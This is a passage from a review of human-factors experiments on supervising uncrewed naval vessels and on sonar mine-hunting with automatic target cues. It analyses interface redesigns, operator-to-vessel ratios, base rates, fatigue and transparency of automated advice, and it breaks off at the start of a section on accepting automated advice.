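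Budget cuts ruled out tests on the water, and the Navy had only one USV available. The team instead connected the Navy's control software to a commercial sailing game, which supplied each boat's camera images.

### Two boats in the Aegean

Each participant sat at two screens and took either one or two simulated USVs from the host ship, USS Freedom, to a submarine-hunting area off Greece. One researcher played the mission supervisor and gave orders by voice. Another, out of sight, set off alarms and steered the other vessels. The participant drove each boat to its first waypoint, then set it to follow a programmed route. Along the way, the participant had to report waypoints and other vessels, inspect an oil rig with a zoom camera, and report engine temperature alarms within ten seconds.

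In the two-boat missions, the second boat had no working radar. The host ship's radar covered it as far as its second waypoint, but after that only the cameras showed what was ahead. Participants knew this from their briefing. The boats could not avoid collisions by themselves, so if the participant overlooked a vessel on a collision course, the boat would hit it.

The participants were 32 enlisted sailors, mostly sonar technicians and mine warfare specialists. Twenty had driven a real USV, but only four in the previous six months. Each sailor belonged to one of five groups, which the team compared in four phases. Phase 1 compared controlling one boat with controlling two, using the original interface. Phases 2 and 3 tested two successive redesigns with two boats. Phase 4 compared the original interface with the final one, using one boat. The table shows the share of correct responses for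 the four groups with the clearest published scores.

| | One boat, original interface | Two boats, original interface | Two boats, first redesign | Two boats, final redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Alarm responses | 58% | 33% or 38% | 63% or 66% | 95% |
| Collision avoidance | 83% | 50% | 84% | Slightly lower |
| All tasks | 86% | 65% | Between 65% and 89% | 89% |

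Adding a second boat made performance worse on every type of task. However, sailors with only one boat got 42% of the alarm responses wrong, so the number of boats did not explain all of the errors.

### What the redesign changed

In 2008, six sailors tried the original interface while thinking aloud. They made many errors, and the team concluded that the display did too little to show which control mode the boat was in. Steering was also slow, because a sailor who spotted an obstacle on the video had to look at the other screen, click several times to turn the boat, and look back to check that it was turning. Five buttons were red during normal operation, the same colour as the alarm.

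The team first planned to merge the video and the chart into one wrap-around picture. Four sonar technicians who reviewed drawings in 2009 objected that they would lose their bearings if the chart turned with the boat. They thought of themselves as aboard the host ship, with the USV as a distant sensor, and wanted to find the ship on the chart at a glance. The team therefore kept the chart separate and drew radar contacts and waypoints on the forward video, which combined the pictures from three cameras into a 180-degree view like a windscreen. They also replaced the mouse with a game controller for steering, so a sailor could turn the boat without looking away from the video.

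With these changes, collision avoidance with two boats rose from 50% to 84%. The final version added spoken alerts, such as "USV One, high engine temperature", with a male voice for one boat and a female voice for the other. Alarm responses then rose to 95%. Osga and colleagues credit the speech, but that version also had a much larger flashing alarm icon, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

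Testing also exposed small but dangerous faults. Participants accidentally put a boat into reverse with the joystick, so the team moved reverse to a menu. Others left the zoom camera pointing sideways and later assumed it was facing forward. The final version has an icon showing the camera's position and lets the operator turn it forward again by pressing the joystick.

Collision avoidance did not improve further. With the final interface, participants avoided every vessel that appeared on radar or another sensor, but failed to avoid half of those that appeared only on camera. The script seems to contain two such camera-only encounters per mission, so the 50% figure is probably based on about 20 encounters. Many participants had stopped watching the forward video to deal with something else, such as an alarm. Two saw the other vessel on the video but did nothing because no radar contact confirmed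 it.

The better alarms may even have contributed to this. An alert that a sailor cannot ignore draws attention to one boat's engine when the other boat may be heading for a collision. Collision avoidance fell slightly after the team added speech, which fits this explanation, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

Osga and colleagues also estimated how long an operator needs to search the sea ahead. They used an eye tracker as people looked for a single dark pixel on a simulated horizon. Finding it took an average of 18 fixations (pauses of the eye) and 5.3 seconds. A USV at 20 knots, the speed ordered in the scenario, covers about 55 metres in that time. The team suggested that software could track operators' gaze and signal when they had searched long enough to switch safely to the other boat. The estimate comes from 24 trials with a sharp target, a flat sea and an empty sky, so a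 real search would probably take longer.

### Weighing the Navy scores

Each sailor in the one-boat groups accounted for a quarter of the group's score, so one confused sailor could lower it by up to 25 percentage points. Different sailors tested each version, and their experience with a real USV ranged from none to more than 20 hours, so some of the difference between versions may come from differences between the sailors.

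The statistical analysis overstates how certain the results are. Osga and colleagues pooled all the responses in a group and treated each as an independent trial. But a sailor who misses one alarm is likely to miss the next, so six responses from one sailor provide less evidence than one response from each of six sailors. They also treated one group's success rate as the exact expected rate for the next group, although it came from as few as four people.

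Some of the published figures conflict. With two boats and the original interface, the alarm score is 38% in one place and 33% in two others. For the first redesign, it is 66% in one comparison and 63% in the next. These differences are too small to change the conclusion. The team also reports that, with the final interface, collisions with vessels missing from radar were twice as likely as collisions with the others. This cannot be right if participants avoided all the others. Perhaps the team meant that participants were half as likely to avoid a vessel missing from radar.

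Another weakness of the one-boat comparison is that the published script is for two boats, with the engine alarms on one and most of the dangerous encounters on the other. It is unclear how many of these encounters the one-boat groups faced, so the fall from 83% to 50% may partly reflect harder encounters.

Participants also had only about 30 minutes of training. More practice might have helped users of the original interface most, since they had more menus to learn, and this would shrink the redesign's advantage. Several participants said they don't routinely report waypoints or harmless vessels in real operations, so some of their reporting "errors" were probably habits.

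One of the Navy's criteria for adopting the interface was that an operator could run two boats continuously. Osga and colleagues judged that the final version met this criterion because no participant had to suspend the mission. This is a generous test, since a real USV that hit another vessel would probably have ended its mission there. They were more cautious in their main conclusions, where they found the original interface unsafe for two boats and thought that even the new one might need better sensors and obstacle avoidance in crowded water.

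A real crew would also have had more options than the participants. It could slow both boats, make one wait, send the boat without radar behind the one with it, or divide the work between two people. Osga and colleagues cite research in which pairs performed better when one person drove both vehicles and the other interpreted both sets of sensor data than when each took one vehicle.

The improvement from the redesign is large enough to believe, at least for alarms, but the exact percentages are not a good basis for setting crew sizes.

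### One, three or six merchant vessels

A Dutch study gave participants vessels that were supposed to avoid traffic by themselves. The master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) tested the first control station built by MARIN, a maritime research institute. The station's layout followed the one proposed by the MUNIN project, the source of the figure of six ships per operator.

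The 13 participants were civilians aged 21 to 72: eight current or former mariners, three maritime students or recent graduates, and two people who worked in port traffic control. Four monitored one vessel, four monitored three and five monitored six. Each did four half-hour sessions. The first was uneventful, to build trust in the automation. The others, in random order, included a ship that broke the collision rules, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure.

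Participants rated their own workload and situation awareness after each session. On scales where lower is better, average workload was 1.80 with one vessel, 2.58 with three and 2.66 with six. The awareness ratings were almost identical, at 1.82, 2.55 and 2.61. Most of the increase was between one and three vessels, but with such small groups, only the difference between one and six was statistically significant.

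Participants took an average of 37 seconds to react to an incident when controlling one vessel, 25 seconds with three and 52 seconds with six, but these differences were not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how close their vessels came to others. Participants who felt more aware thought they had performed better, but they did not keep their vessels significantly further from danger. Operators' ratings alone could therefore mislead a navy deciding how many vessels to assign to each operator.

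When a participant with several vessels selected one on the status display, the radar switched to it but the control window did not. As a result, some participants took control of the wrong vessel, which Arholm calls "ship confusion", and at least one ran a vessel aground. On two occasions in the session without any planned incident, participants with six vessels slowed one down manually, turned to the others, and returned to find it aground.

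Arholm kept alarms discreet, with no sounds or pop-ups, so that participants would not rely on them too much. When the rudder failed, a panel at the edge of the left-hand screen turned red. Most participants were slow to notice, and the average reaction time was 55 seconds. Eye tracking helps explain the delay, as about 70% of fixations were on the chart and the alarm panel received the fewest. The Navy's final interface used speech and large flashing icons, and its users responded correctly to 95% of alarms. The two experiments are too different to compare scores directly, but a colour change at the edge of a screen seems a poor way to alert someone who is watching several vessels.

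Controlling one vessel was not ideal either. Participants in that group tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. Four participants thought they could not do the job for more than an hour. Participants' answers on how many vessels one person could safely supervise ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

Arholm concluded that the station did not support controlling more than one vessel and recommended that future stations should. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they can't show whether a better interface would make it safe to control three or six. Most participants also found the simulated traffic too light, so the gap between the groups could have been wider in a busy strait.

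### Newer experiments

The best recent comparison is a Norwegian study, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), in which 32 people supervised either one vessel or three. Performance was worse with three vessels. According to Veitch's 2023 dataset for the study, the vessels were simulated autonomous ferries and the participants were expert navigators and video game players.

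The experiment also varied four other conditions: the participant's background, the length of the quiet period beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether a decision support system was available. Combining the conditions at random let every participant contribute evidence about all five, which makes better use of 32 people than the Navy's separate groups did. Participants also performed worse when they had only 20 seconds to act and when they had no decision support. A longer quiet period made them more bored but affected their performance only slightly, and neither navigators nor gamers did better than the other group.

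The finding about gamers may help a navy that wants to recruit operators without bridge experience, but only for short, well-defined interventions, because nobody in the experiment had to manage a vessel for a full watch. Thirty minutes is also a short wait, so the small effect of waiting is weak evidence of what would happen after six hours.

Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, found only eight empirical studies that met their criteria, and infer from the Norwegian results that the ratio of operators to vessels needs more research. In one of the eight, by Li and colleagues, each operator ran two vessels at different times of day. Experienced operators reported less workload but took longer, which the reviewers interpret as caution. Choosing operators by speed alone could therefore be a mistake. Performance was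 best at a medium workload, which fits the boredom at MARIN, but the experiment kept the number of vessels at two, so it can't show how many would produce that workload.

Researchers are still working on the interface problems that the Navy team tackled. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that many systems for supervising several drones split information between separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, so operators struggle to form a coherent picture. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested touch alerts for people supervising ground and air vehicles. Touch alerts, with or without a visual alert, improved awareness compared with visual alerts alone and did not increase workload. This supports the Navy team's decision to stop relying on vision, and touch could be useful in a control room where several people are talking.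 But participants rated their own awareness and workload, and the MARIN results are a reason to want evidence of better decisions as well.

Naval researchers have also questioned whether such experiments resemble operators' future work. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, expect operators to supervise increasingly capable vehicles amid strong pressure to reduce crews. Yet most experiments require frequent interaction with the automation so that researchers have something to measure. *Research Considerations and Tools for Evaluating Human-Automation Interaction with Future Unmanned Systems* argues that this limits how widely the results apply, since automation is usually meant to reduce such interaction. In addition to speed and accuracy, the chapter recommends measuring the operator's state with continuous eye tracking and questions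 about workload, fatigue and awareness.

The US Naval Research Laboratory built a simulator for this kind of work, the Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed (SCOUT). Its researchers have used it to study ways of measuring workload and situation awareness. They have also worked on rating how hard it is to divide vehicles among competing objectives, and on advice that accounts for how much risk the operator wants to accept. Eye tracking is especially useful when a supervisor has little to do, because someone who presses no buttons for ten minutes may be watching every vehicle carefully or none of them. It could have shown how long each sailor in the Navy study left the forward video unwatched. But eye tracking shows only where people look, and they may not understand what they see, as with the two sailors who watched an obstacle approach without acting.

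### When the vessel avoids collisions itself

The boats in the Navy study had no automatic collision avoidance, so the operator could leave one unattended only while the water ahead was clear, which kept fan-out low. Automatic avoidance removes much of this watching and steering, but the operator then has to judge whether the software has detected another ship and when to override it.

The MARIN participants found this difficult. They knew that their vessels should keep one nautical mile from others, but all 13 reported that the display did not show whether a vessel had detected a ship or what it planned to do. When another ship approached head-on, only two participants waited long enough for their vessel to act. The rest took manual control first, and some participants tried to steer almost all their vessels remotely throughout. An operator who does this gains little from the automation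 but still has to check it.

How many vessels a person can supervise also depends on whether the operator or the software is responsible for detecting problems. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator who keeps assessing the traffic and decides whether to take over from one who stands by until the system signals that it needs help. Participants in the Norwegian experiment did both, first taking control after the automation detected a critical event and handed over, then having to detect one themselves. An operator on standby can supervise more vessels, but only if the software can detect when it needs help.

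Software that relied on radar would not alert the operator in the cases that the Navy's sailors found hardest. Osga and colleagues were worried about floating oil drums and wooden pallets, which can sink a small USV without appearing on radar. A radar-based system would take over the encounters that sailors already handled perfectly with the final interface, leaving the operator with the ones that sailors missed half the time and with less reason to watch the camera.

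The nearest equivalent at MARIN was the vessel that appeared suddenly and that the automation failed to deal with. Participants took 65 seconds on average to react, and most collided or ran aground. The longer of the two time limits in the Norwegian experiment was 60 seconds. The tasks differed, so a navy shouldn't treat 65 seconds as a standard reaction time, but a design that relies on a supervisor of several boats to rescue one within 20 seconds looks very optimistic.

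Better use of cameras could help the software miss fewer hazards. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explores hazard detection with vision-language models, AI systems that interpret pictures and text together. In its live trial, five participants took over a real autonomous vessel, and the researchers interviewed them about awareness, workload and trust. Five interviews can help improve a control station, but they can't show how often people catch what the software misses. A more direct test would repeat the Navy's camera-only encounters using boats that avoid everything they detect, and count how many of the remaining hazards operators notice with one, two and three boats.

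## Experiments on mine hunting with automatic target cues

Like someone supervising a boat that avoids whatever it detects, a sonar analyst has to catch the hazards that software misses. The analyst usually has more time, because they search the recordings after the UUV has returned. Researchers can also score this work precisely by planting known targets in real sonar images and counting the ones people find.

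### How analysts search sonar images

A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides of the vehicle and records the echoes. Each pulse adds one line to a long image of the seabed, in which an echo's delay determines a point's distance from the sonar and its strength determines the point's brightness. An object standing on the bottom appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. The shadow's length and shape help the analyst judge the object's height.

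The same object can look quite different on two passes. *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition* (Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues, 2026) lists range, viewing angle, burial and seabed type among the causes. A rock may look like a mine from one side, and a half-buried mine may blend into the clutter around it.

The analyst scrolls along the strip, adjusting brightness and contrast and measuring anything suspicious. When US Navy operators find something, they mark it, name the type of object and rate their confidence (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*). The rating helps determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy the object.

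A second reviewer can catch objects that the first one missed. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes how SAIC, a large US technology contractor, had a junior hydrographer scan the images from its hydrographic surveys and a more senior one then check the results. SAIC wanted software to reduce this labour.

Developers of automatic target cueing software have to decide how much evidence it needs before it draws a box or circle around something. For mines, they generally require little evidence, because a missed mine does much more harm than a false cue. The exact settings of naval systems are secret.

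### Separating sensitivity from bias

Researchers can describe this choice using signal detection theory. When an image contains a mine, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. When there is no mine, reporting one is a false alarm and passing the image as clear is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of mines reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of mine-free images reported as containing a mine.

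Both rates rise if a person or program simply reports more mines, so neither can show alone who is better at telling mines from rocks. The theory therefore combines them into two other measures:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means discrimination no better than guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. A negative bias is "liberal", meaning that the person or program readily reports mines, and a positive bias is "conservative".

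Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, built a simulated aid with two settings that differed almost only in response bias. They report a d′ of 2.00 for both settings. The d′ and bias values in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 (78%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
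| Mine-free images marked | 6 of 50 (12%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Images judged correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| Response bias (c) | +0.20 | −0.29 |

The first setting is conservative, with 11 misses and six false alarms, so it is probably a poor match for naval software. The more liberal setting finds six more mines and raises six more false alarms. Overall accuracy stays the same, but a navy would much prefer the liberal setting's errors.

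### Does telling people the false-alarm rate help?

Knocton and colleagues recruited 70 students at Dalhousie University in Canada, with an average age of 20. The students played a naval commander checking images from an uncrewed submarine. The images showed real seabed, and half of them contained a synthetic mine with realistic shadows and noise. For each image, students either clicked on the mine or chose "no mine".

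After a training block with feedback, the students completed two unaided blocks of 50 images and two aided blocks of 100, one at each setting. They received no feedback in these four blocks. Before each aided block, the researchers told one randomly chosen group what false-alarm rate to expect and that the software might find more or fewer mines as a result. The other group had to work this out from experience.

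Students who knew the rate trusted the software more. The effect was modest: knowing the rate explained about 6% of the variation in trust not explained by other factors (partial eta-squared = 0.06). The script also told these students that their commander had chosen the setting, which alone may have reassured them.

The information also made the students' bias more stable. In the uninformed group, average bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01 when the software raised more false alarms, so the students had become more willing to report mines even though the number of mines was the same. In the informed group, the fall from 1.12 to 1.09 was not significant. All four averages are positive, so by this measure the students were reluctant to report a mine even with the liberal aid.

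Neither the information nor the aid made the students better at finding mines. Their average accuracy was 70% in the first unaided block and 84% in the second, compared with 81% and 82% with the aid. The second unaided block is the fairer comparison because they were still learning during the first. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the high false-alarm setting than in the second unaided block.

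The software alone was right on 83% of images, about as accurate as the students were with or without it. A student who was 84% accurate could have reached about 90% with the software by requiring less evidence of a mine inside a marked box and more elsewhere, if the student and the software made their mistakes on different images. They probably shared some mistakes, since a faint mine is hard for both, so 90% is an upper limit, but the students got none of the possible gain.

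Trained analysts might do better. Knocton and colleagues point out that an experienced operator would quickly recognise many of the software's false alarms, which novices can easily mistake for hits.

### When mines are rare

Half of the students' images contained a mine. Mines are far rarer on the real seabed, so a cue there is much less likely to be correct. The next table applies the same hit and false-alarm rates to 10,000 images.

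| | Half contain a mine, 12% false alarms | 1 in 100 contains a mine, 12% false alarms | 1 in 100 contains a mine, 24% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines present | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct cues | 3,900 | 78 | 90 |
| False cues | 600 | 1,188 | 2,376 |
| Chance that a cue is right | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Mines without a cue | 1,100 | 22 | 10 |

The chance that a cue is right, or its positive predictive value, drops from 87% to 6% because there are so many mine-free images that the 12% wrongly cued greatly outnumber the mines. An analyst therefore has to check about 16 cues for each mine, even though the software tells mines from rocks as well as before.

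When mines are rare, the liberal setting finds 12 more mines but adds 1,188 false cues, or 99 for each extra mine. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a false cue takes to dismiss. At ten seconds each, dismissing the extra cues would take a little over three hours, which most commanders would accept for 12 mines. If even a tenth of the extra cues needed a diver, the setting could be unworkable.

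A detector's sensitivity score doesn't show how much inspection work it creates for the operator. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026), which covers detecting land mines from drones, notes that a detector can score well on a standard accuracy measure while ranking false candidates above real targets. It recommends measuring how many candidates and how much target-free ground a person has to inspect before reaching each mine. A navy could compare two sonar programs in the same way.

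Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore alerts, including correct ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Knocton and colleagues cite research in which people followed an aid's alerts less when the alerts were less likely to be correct. Smith and colleagues describe a simulation with uncrewed aircraft in which people responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when the system raised many false ones.

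The kind of mistake an aid makes seems to matter as well as the number. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues review, people lost trust in an aid that got easy targets wrong, even though it was perfect on the hard ones. But in a luggage-screening study, people found more threats when the false cues fell on objects that looked nothing like a threat. Perhaps a false cue on an obvious tyre is quick to dismiss and keeps analysts engaged, but lowers their opinion of the software. If so, developers who remove only the most obvious false cues might raise trust without improving detection.

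Knocton and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect on trust, which was about the same at both settings. However, their experiment was unlikely to produce one. Cues were right 87% of the time at one setting and 79% at the other, and without feedback the students could seldom be sure that an alarm was false. These conditions are very different from those of an analyst whose last 15 cues were all rocks.

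That analyst would be right to expect the next cue to be another rock. Skipping the check would still be a mistake, because the cue raises the chance of a mine from 1% to 6%. Disuse can therefore occur when analysts judge the software accurately but give too little weight to the consequences of missing a mine.

Some designs avoid the problem by showing people only what the software has picked out. R&D World reported an experiment from the University of California, San Diego, in which every participant did better on pre-screened sonar images than on the full set, and some also beat the software. This result is more encouraging than the Canadian one, and base rates may explain why. In the example with rare mines, pre-screening would reduce 10,000 images to 1,266 and make mines six times as common among them. However, analysts would never see the 22 mines that the software did not mark, so they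 could not correct those misses.

### Navy personnel over 24 hours awake

Smith and colleagues recruited 41 active-duty US military personnel who do this work, all from training units and with formal training in the task. They analysed the results of 36 and excluded the other five because they could not confirm that those participants had stayed awake throughout.

The participants searched real sonar recordings from practice missions, to which the researchers had added synthetic targets. Each recording had five targets of the main type and five of two other types. In sessions with cues, a dashed circle marked possible targets of the main type, and the participant had to accept or reject each one. Smith and colleagues could not publish the software's error rates because the rates imitated those of systems in service.

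Each participant did four sessions, starting at 07:00, 18:00, about 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. All the sessions had cues except one of the first two. By the last session, average sleepiness had risen from 4.0 to 8.1 on a nine-point scale, where 9 means fighting sleep.

| | Alert, no cues | Alert, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
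| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1–7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| False cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |

A′ is an alternative to d′ that makes fewer assumptions about the data. It ranges from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing, so 0.6 is low, largely because of how the study scored responses. It counted a correct rejection only when a participant identified one of the other target types or rejected a false cue, not when they correctly passed over empty seabed. The false-alarm rates, between 73% and 82%, are high for the same reason and are not comparable with those in the Canadian study.

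Cues made almost no difference while people were alert. Smith and colleagues express effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Sessions with and without cues differed by 0.02 in hit rate and 0.07 in sensitivity. The 95% interval for the hit rate ran from −0.34 to 0.29, so a small benefit or a small harm is possible. People took 14 minutes longer with cues on average, but the evidence for a real difference was weak.

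Detection then held steady through the night. The evidence was about ten to one in favour of no change in sensitivity. The estimated size of any change was 0.29, with a wide interval of 0.01 to 0.86.

Participants' judgement of their own work did get worse. The match between confidence and accuracy, which measures how well a person's ratings separate hits from false alarms, fell by 0.43 standard deviations between the alert session and the last one (95% interval 0.10 to 0.77). Confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6 out of 5, but confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. The tired analysts' list would contain as many mines, but a commander would find it harder to decide which contacts to investigate first.

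Participants' trust in the cues fell by 0.57 standard deviations over the same period (95% interval 0.20 to 0.94), but they kept accepting and rejecting cues at about the same rates. At MARIN, people's ratings of their own awareness were also a poor guide to their performance. A navy that monitored trust by questionnaire could conclude that its analysts were abandoning the software when they were using it as before.

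The results cannot show that the cues protected anyone from fatigue, because the only session without cues took place when participants were alert. Testing this would have required some participants to search without cues in the middle of the night, but Smith and colleagues explain that the operators were available only briefly during their training. In their earlier experiment, trained operators maintained their performance without cues through a similar period awake. They therefore attribute the sustained performance to expertise and practice rather than the software, which seems the best reading. Practice could also have hidden some harm from fatigue, since participants were getting used to the task as they grew more tired.

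The cause of the fall in trust is also unclear, because the last session was both the most tiring and the third with the same imperfect software. Smith and colleagues lean towards fatigue because ratings of familiarity did not change, but a rested person could also lose trust after seeing the same errors three times. A comparison group doing three sessions with cues on three ordinary days would help to separate the two explanations.

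The sample is unusually relevant, but each session had only five main targets, so each miss lowered a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Five targets in an hour and a half is also far more than most analysts see. Smith and colleagues note that operators commonly review whole datasets without finding a threat.

Even so, the acceptance rates give a rough idea of what an analyst adds. Suppose an analyst who rejects 22% of correct cues and accepts 27% of false ones reviews the 1,266 cues from the earlier example. The accepted list would contain about 61 mines and 320 other objects, raising the share of real mines from 6% to 16%. The disposal team would have far fewer places to visit, but the analyst would have rejected 17 mines that the software had found. Real analysts might well reject more cues when mines are this rare, which would shorten the list but lose more mines.

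### Long searches with almost nothing to find

During a long search, even rested people tend to miss more signals the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes an argument by the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues that automation makes this decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns an active operator into a monitor. In one of their experiments, people simulating an uncrewed aircraft mission became worse at detecting threat warnings within about 32 minutes.

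Analysts who review sonar after a mission control the pace, adjust the image, make decisions and can take breaks. In the Navy experiment, sleepiness ratings were the same after a session as before it in all but three cases. However, the published hit rates cover whole sessions, so it is unclear whether people missed more targets towards the end.

Rare targets add a separate risk. Smith and colleagues review evidence that people give up a search sooner when targets are uncommon, and that they may stop looking after finding one. A cue could make both habits worse, because an analyst may assume that the software has already marked everything worth seeing. In the example with 12% false alarms, only about one unmarked image in 400 contains a mine. Anyone would find it hard to keep searching the unmarked images carefully, but they contain 22% of the mines.

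Naval analysts often start this search tired, since they may have spent the day launching and monitoring the vehicles that collected the data. *Effects of Fatigue on Operational Performance in Navy Expeditionary Robotics Operators* (2024) followed 39 such operators, in four platoons, through a five-day field exercise, using the same type of sleep-tracking wristband as the cueing experiment. Unlike a laboratory session with a fixed bedtime rule, field measurements like these can show how tired operators get in practice.

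### What newer software leaves to the analyst

Better software could change these results, since an aid that is clearly more accurate than its user can help more. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, tested 14 neural networks on images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines successive echoes into a sharper picture. They trained the networks on two geographic areas and tested them on a third, rotating the areas. Larger networks usually did better. Average precision, which summarises how well a program ranks real targets above other objects, was about 90% for the best network, against 55% and 57% for two smaller networks based on earlier sonar research.

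These scores come from image sets in which about one in five images contained a target. The best balanced score, which combines the share of targets found with the share of cues that are right, was 92%. To monitor training, Moore and colleagues used a mix with far fewer targets, one to every 159 other objects. If both shares were 92% in the test images, only about 24% of the same network's cues would be right in that mix. Moore and colleagues also chose the decision threshold that gave each network its best score, which a navy could not do in advance on an unknown seabed.

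A first program had selected the images by looking for strong echoes, so the network might never receive an image of a mine with a weak echo, even if the mine was large.

Powarzyński and colleagues at the Polish Naval Academy ran a test closer to a real search. They trained five detectors on side-scan images from five UUV missions, then applied them to every image from two other missions. Of these two, the first had 35,672 image patches with 21 marked targets, and the second had 68,741 patches with 251. The patches overlapped, so one object could appear in several.

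Results depended heavily on the mission. The best detector on the first mission scored 0.614 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding targets and locating them accurately, but it scored 0.065 on the second. The detector that had looked best during development came last on the first mission. The ranking on the first mission is uncertain because there were so few targets, but all five detectors did poorly on the second.

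False alarms were the larger burden for an analyst. The most selective detector produced 0.148 false target detections per target-free patch on the first mission and 0.253 on the second, or roughly 5,300 and 17,300 in total. Because of the overlap, the analyst would have fewer separate places to check, perhaps a quarter as many. Some of the false detections may also have been real objects that nobody had labelled. On the first mission, all five detectors found every cylindrical target, but at most 3% of their cylinder detections were correct, even counting only patches that contained a target.

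All five networks were established designs trained on one desktop graphics card, and larger ones might do better. But the test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the same three dummy mines appeared in training and testing. The researchers had also removed 717 development patches they could not label confidently, including nearly 15% of those associated with one mine shape. A wartime analyst cannot set aside ambiguous images, which are probably where a second opinion would be most useful.

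Developers are trying to make better use of the few labelled sonar images available. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) explores training a network on unlabelled sonar images first, since earlier methods often performed poorly when data was scarce. This may help a network recognise more kinds of seabed, but an opponent can still lay a type of mine that no training set includes.

Powarzyński and colleagues recommend using their detectors to rank contacts for a person to inspect, with an analyst making the safety-critical decisions. The work can also be divided between people and software by area of seabed. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) tested this with images from real mine countermeasures exercises off Belgium. A map of how difficult recognition was in each part of the seabed determined which images went to expert operators and which to the software. *On human perception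 and automatic target recognition strategies* had earlier compared several divisions of labour using data from a mine-search exercise at sea, and measured recognition against the human effort each required.

Dividing the work this way addresses the base-rate problem better than adding cues everywhere, because it gives the analyst fewer images and a reason to search them carefully. This approach depends on the map correctly showing where the software works. The drop from 0.614 to 0.065 between two missions is a reason for an analyst to check a sample of the "easy" seabed on every new mission before leaving the rest to the software.

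## Experiments on automated advice and how it is explained

Some software recommends an action, such as which vehicle to send, rather than only cueing an analyst where to look for a target. The operator then has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, in consultation with Australian defence scientists, have run a series of experiments on this decision, mainly to find out whether people use advice better when they can see how the software arrived at it.

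### One mission in the Western Australian task

The participant sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may be aircraft, ground vehicles or USVs. Each vehicle has three scores: travel time, how easily others could detect it, and fuel use. Lower scores are better. Each mission gives the three scores different weights. Symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that change the scores of a vehicle passing through them.

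Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. A USV would arrive in 30 minutes and a drone in 36, but a storm on the USV's route would add ten minutes, so the drone is the better choice. The software does not account for the storm, so it recommends the USV as Plan A and offers the drone as Plan B. The participant must choose between them within 24 to 60 seconds, depending on the version of the task.

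With low transparency, the participant sees only how heavily the software weighted each score. High transparency adds bar graphs that show how the software calculated the scores. The USV's bar for travel time still reads 30, with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compares the graph with the map can see that the software left out the storm and choose Plan B.

Participants receive feedback after every choice. On some missions, the software miscalculates but still recommends the right vehicle, so participants can't do well just by rejecting any advice that contains a visible error.

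### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is information that shows an operator what an automated system is doing, why, and what results it predicts. In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided transparency into three levels, and most of these experiments use their model. Level 1 covers the system's goal and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning. Level 3 adds its projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

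If a USV were about to turn behind a cargo ship, a Level 1 display would show its intended track, which the MARIN control station did not show. A Level 2 display would also show that the USV has to give way and would pass within 200 metres of the ship if it did not turn. A Level 3 display would add the predicted result: the turn should leave a mile between the vessels and delay the USV by four minutes, provided the cargo ship holds its course.

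In the Western Australian task, low transparency roughly matches Level 1, while high transparency covers all three levels. If people do better with high transparency, the experiment can't show whether the reasons or the projections helped. The researchers treat the bar graphs as projections because they show how the weather would affect each vehicle, but the graphs could just as well count as reasons.

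### People accept more good advice but reject no more bad advice

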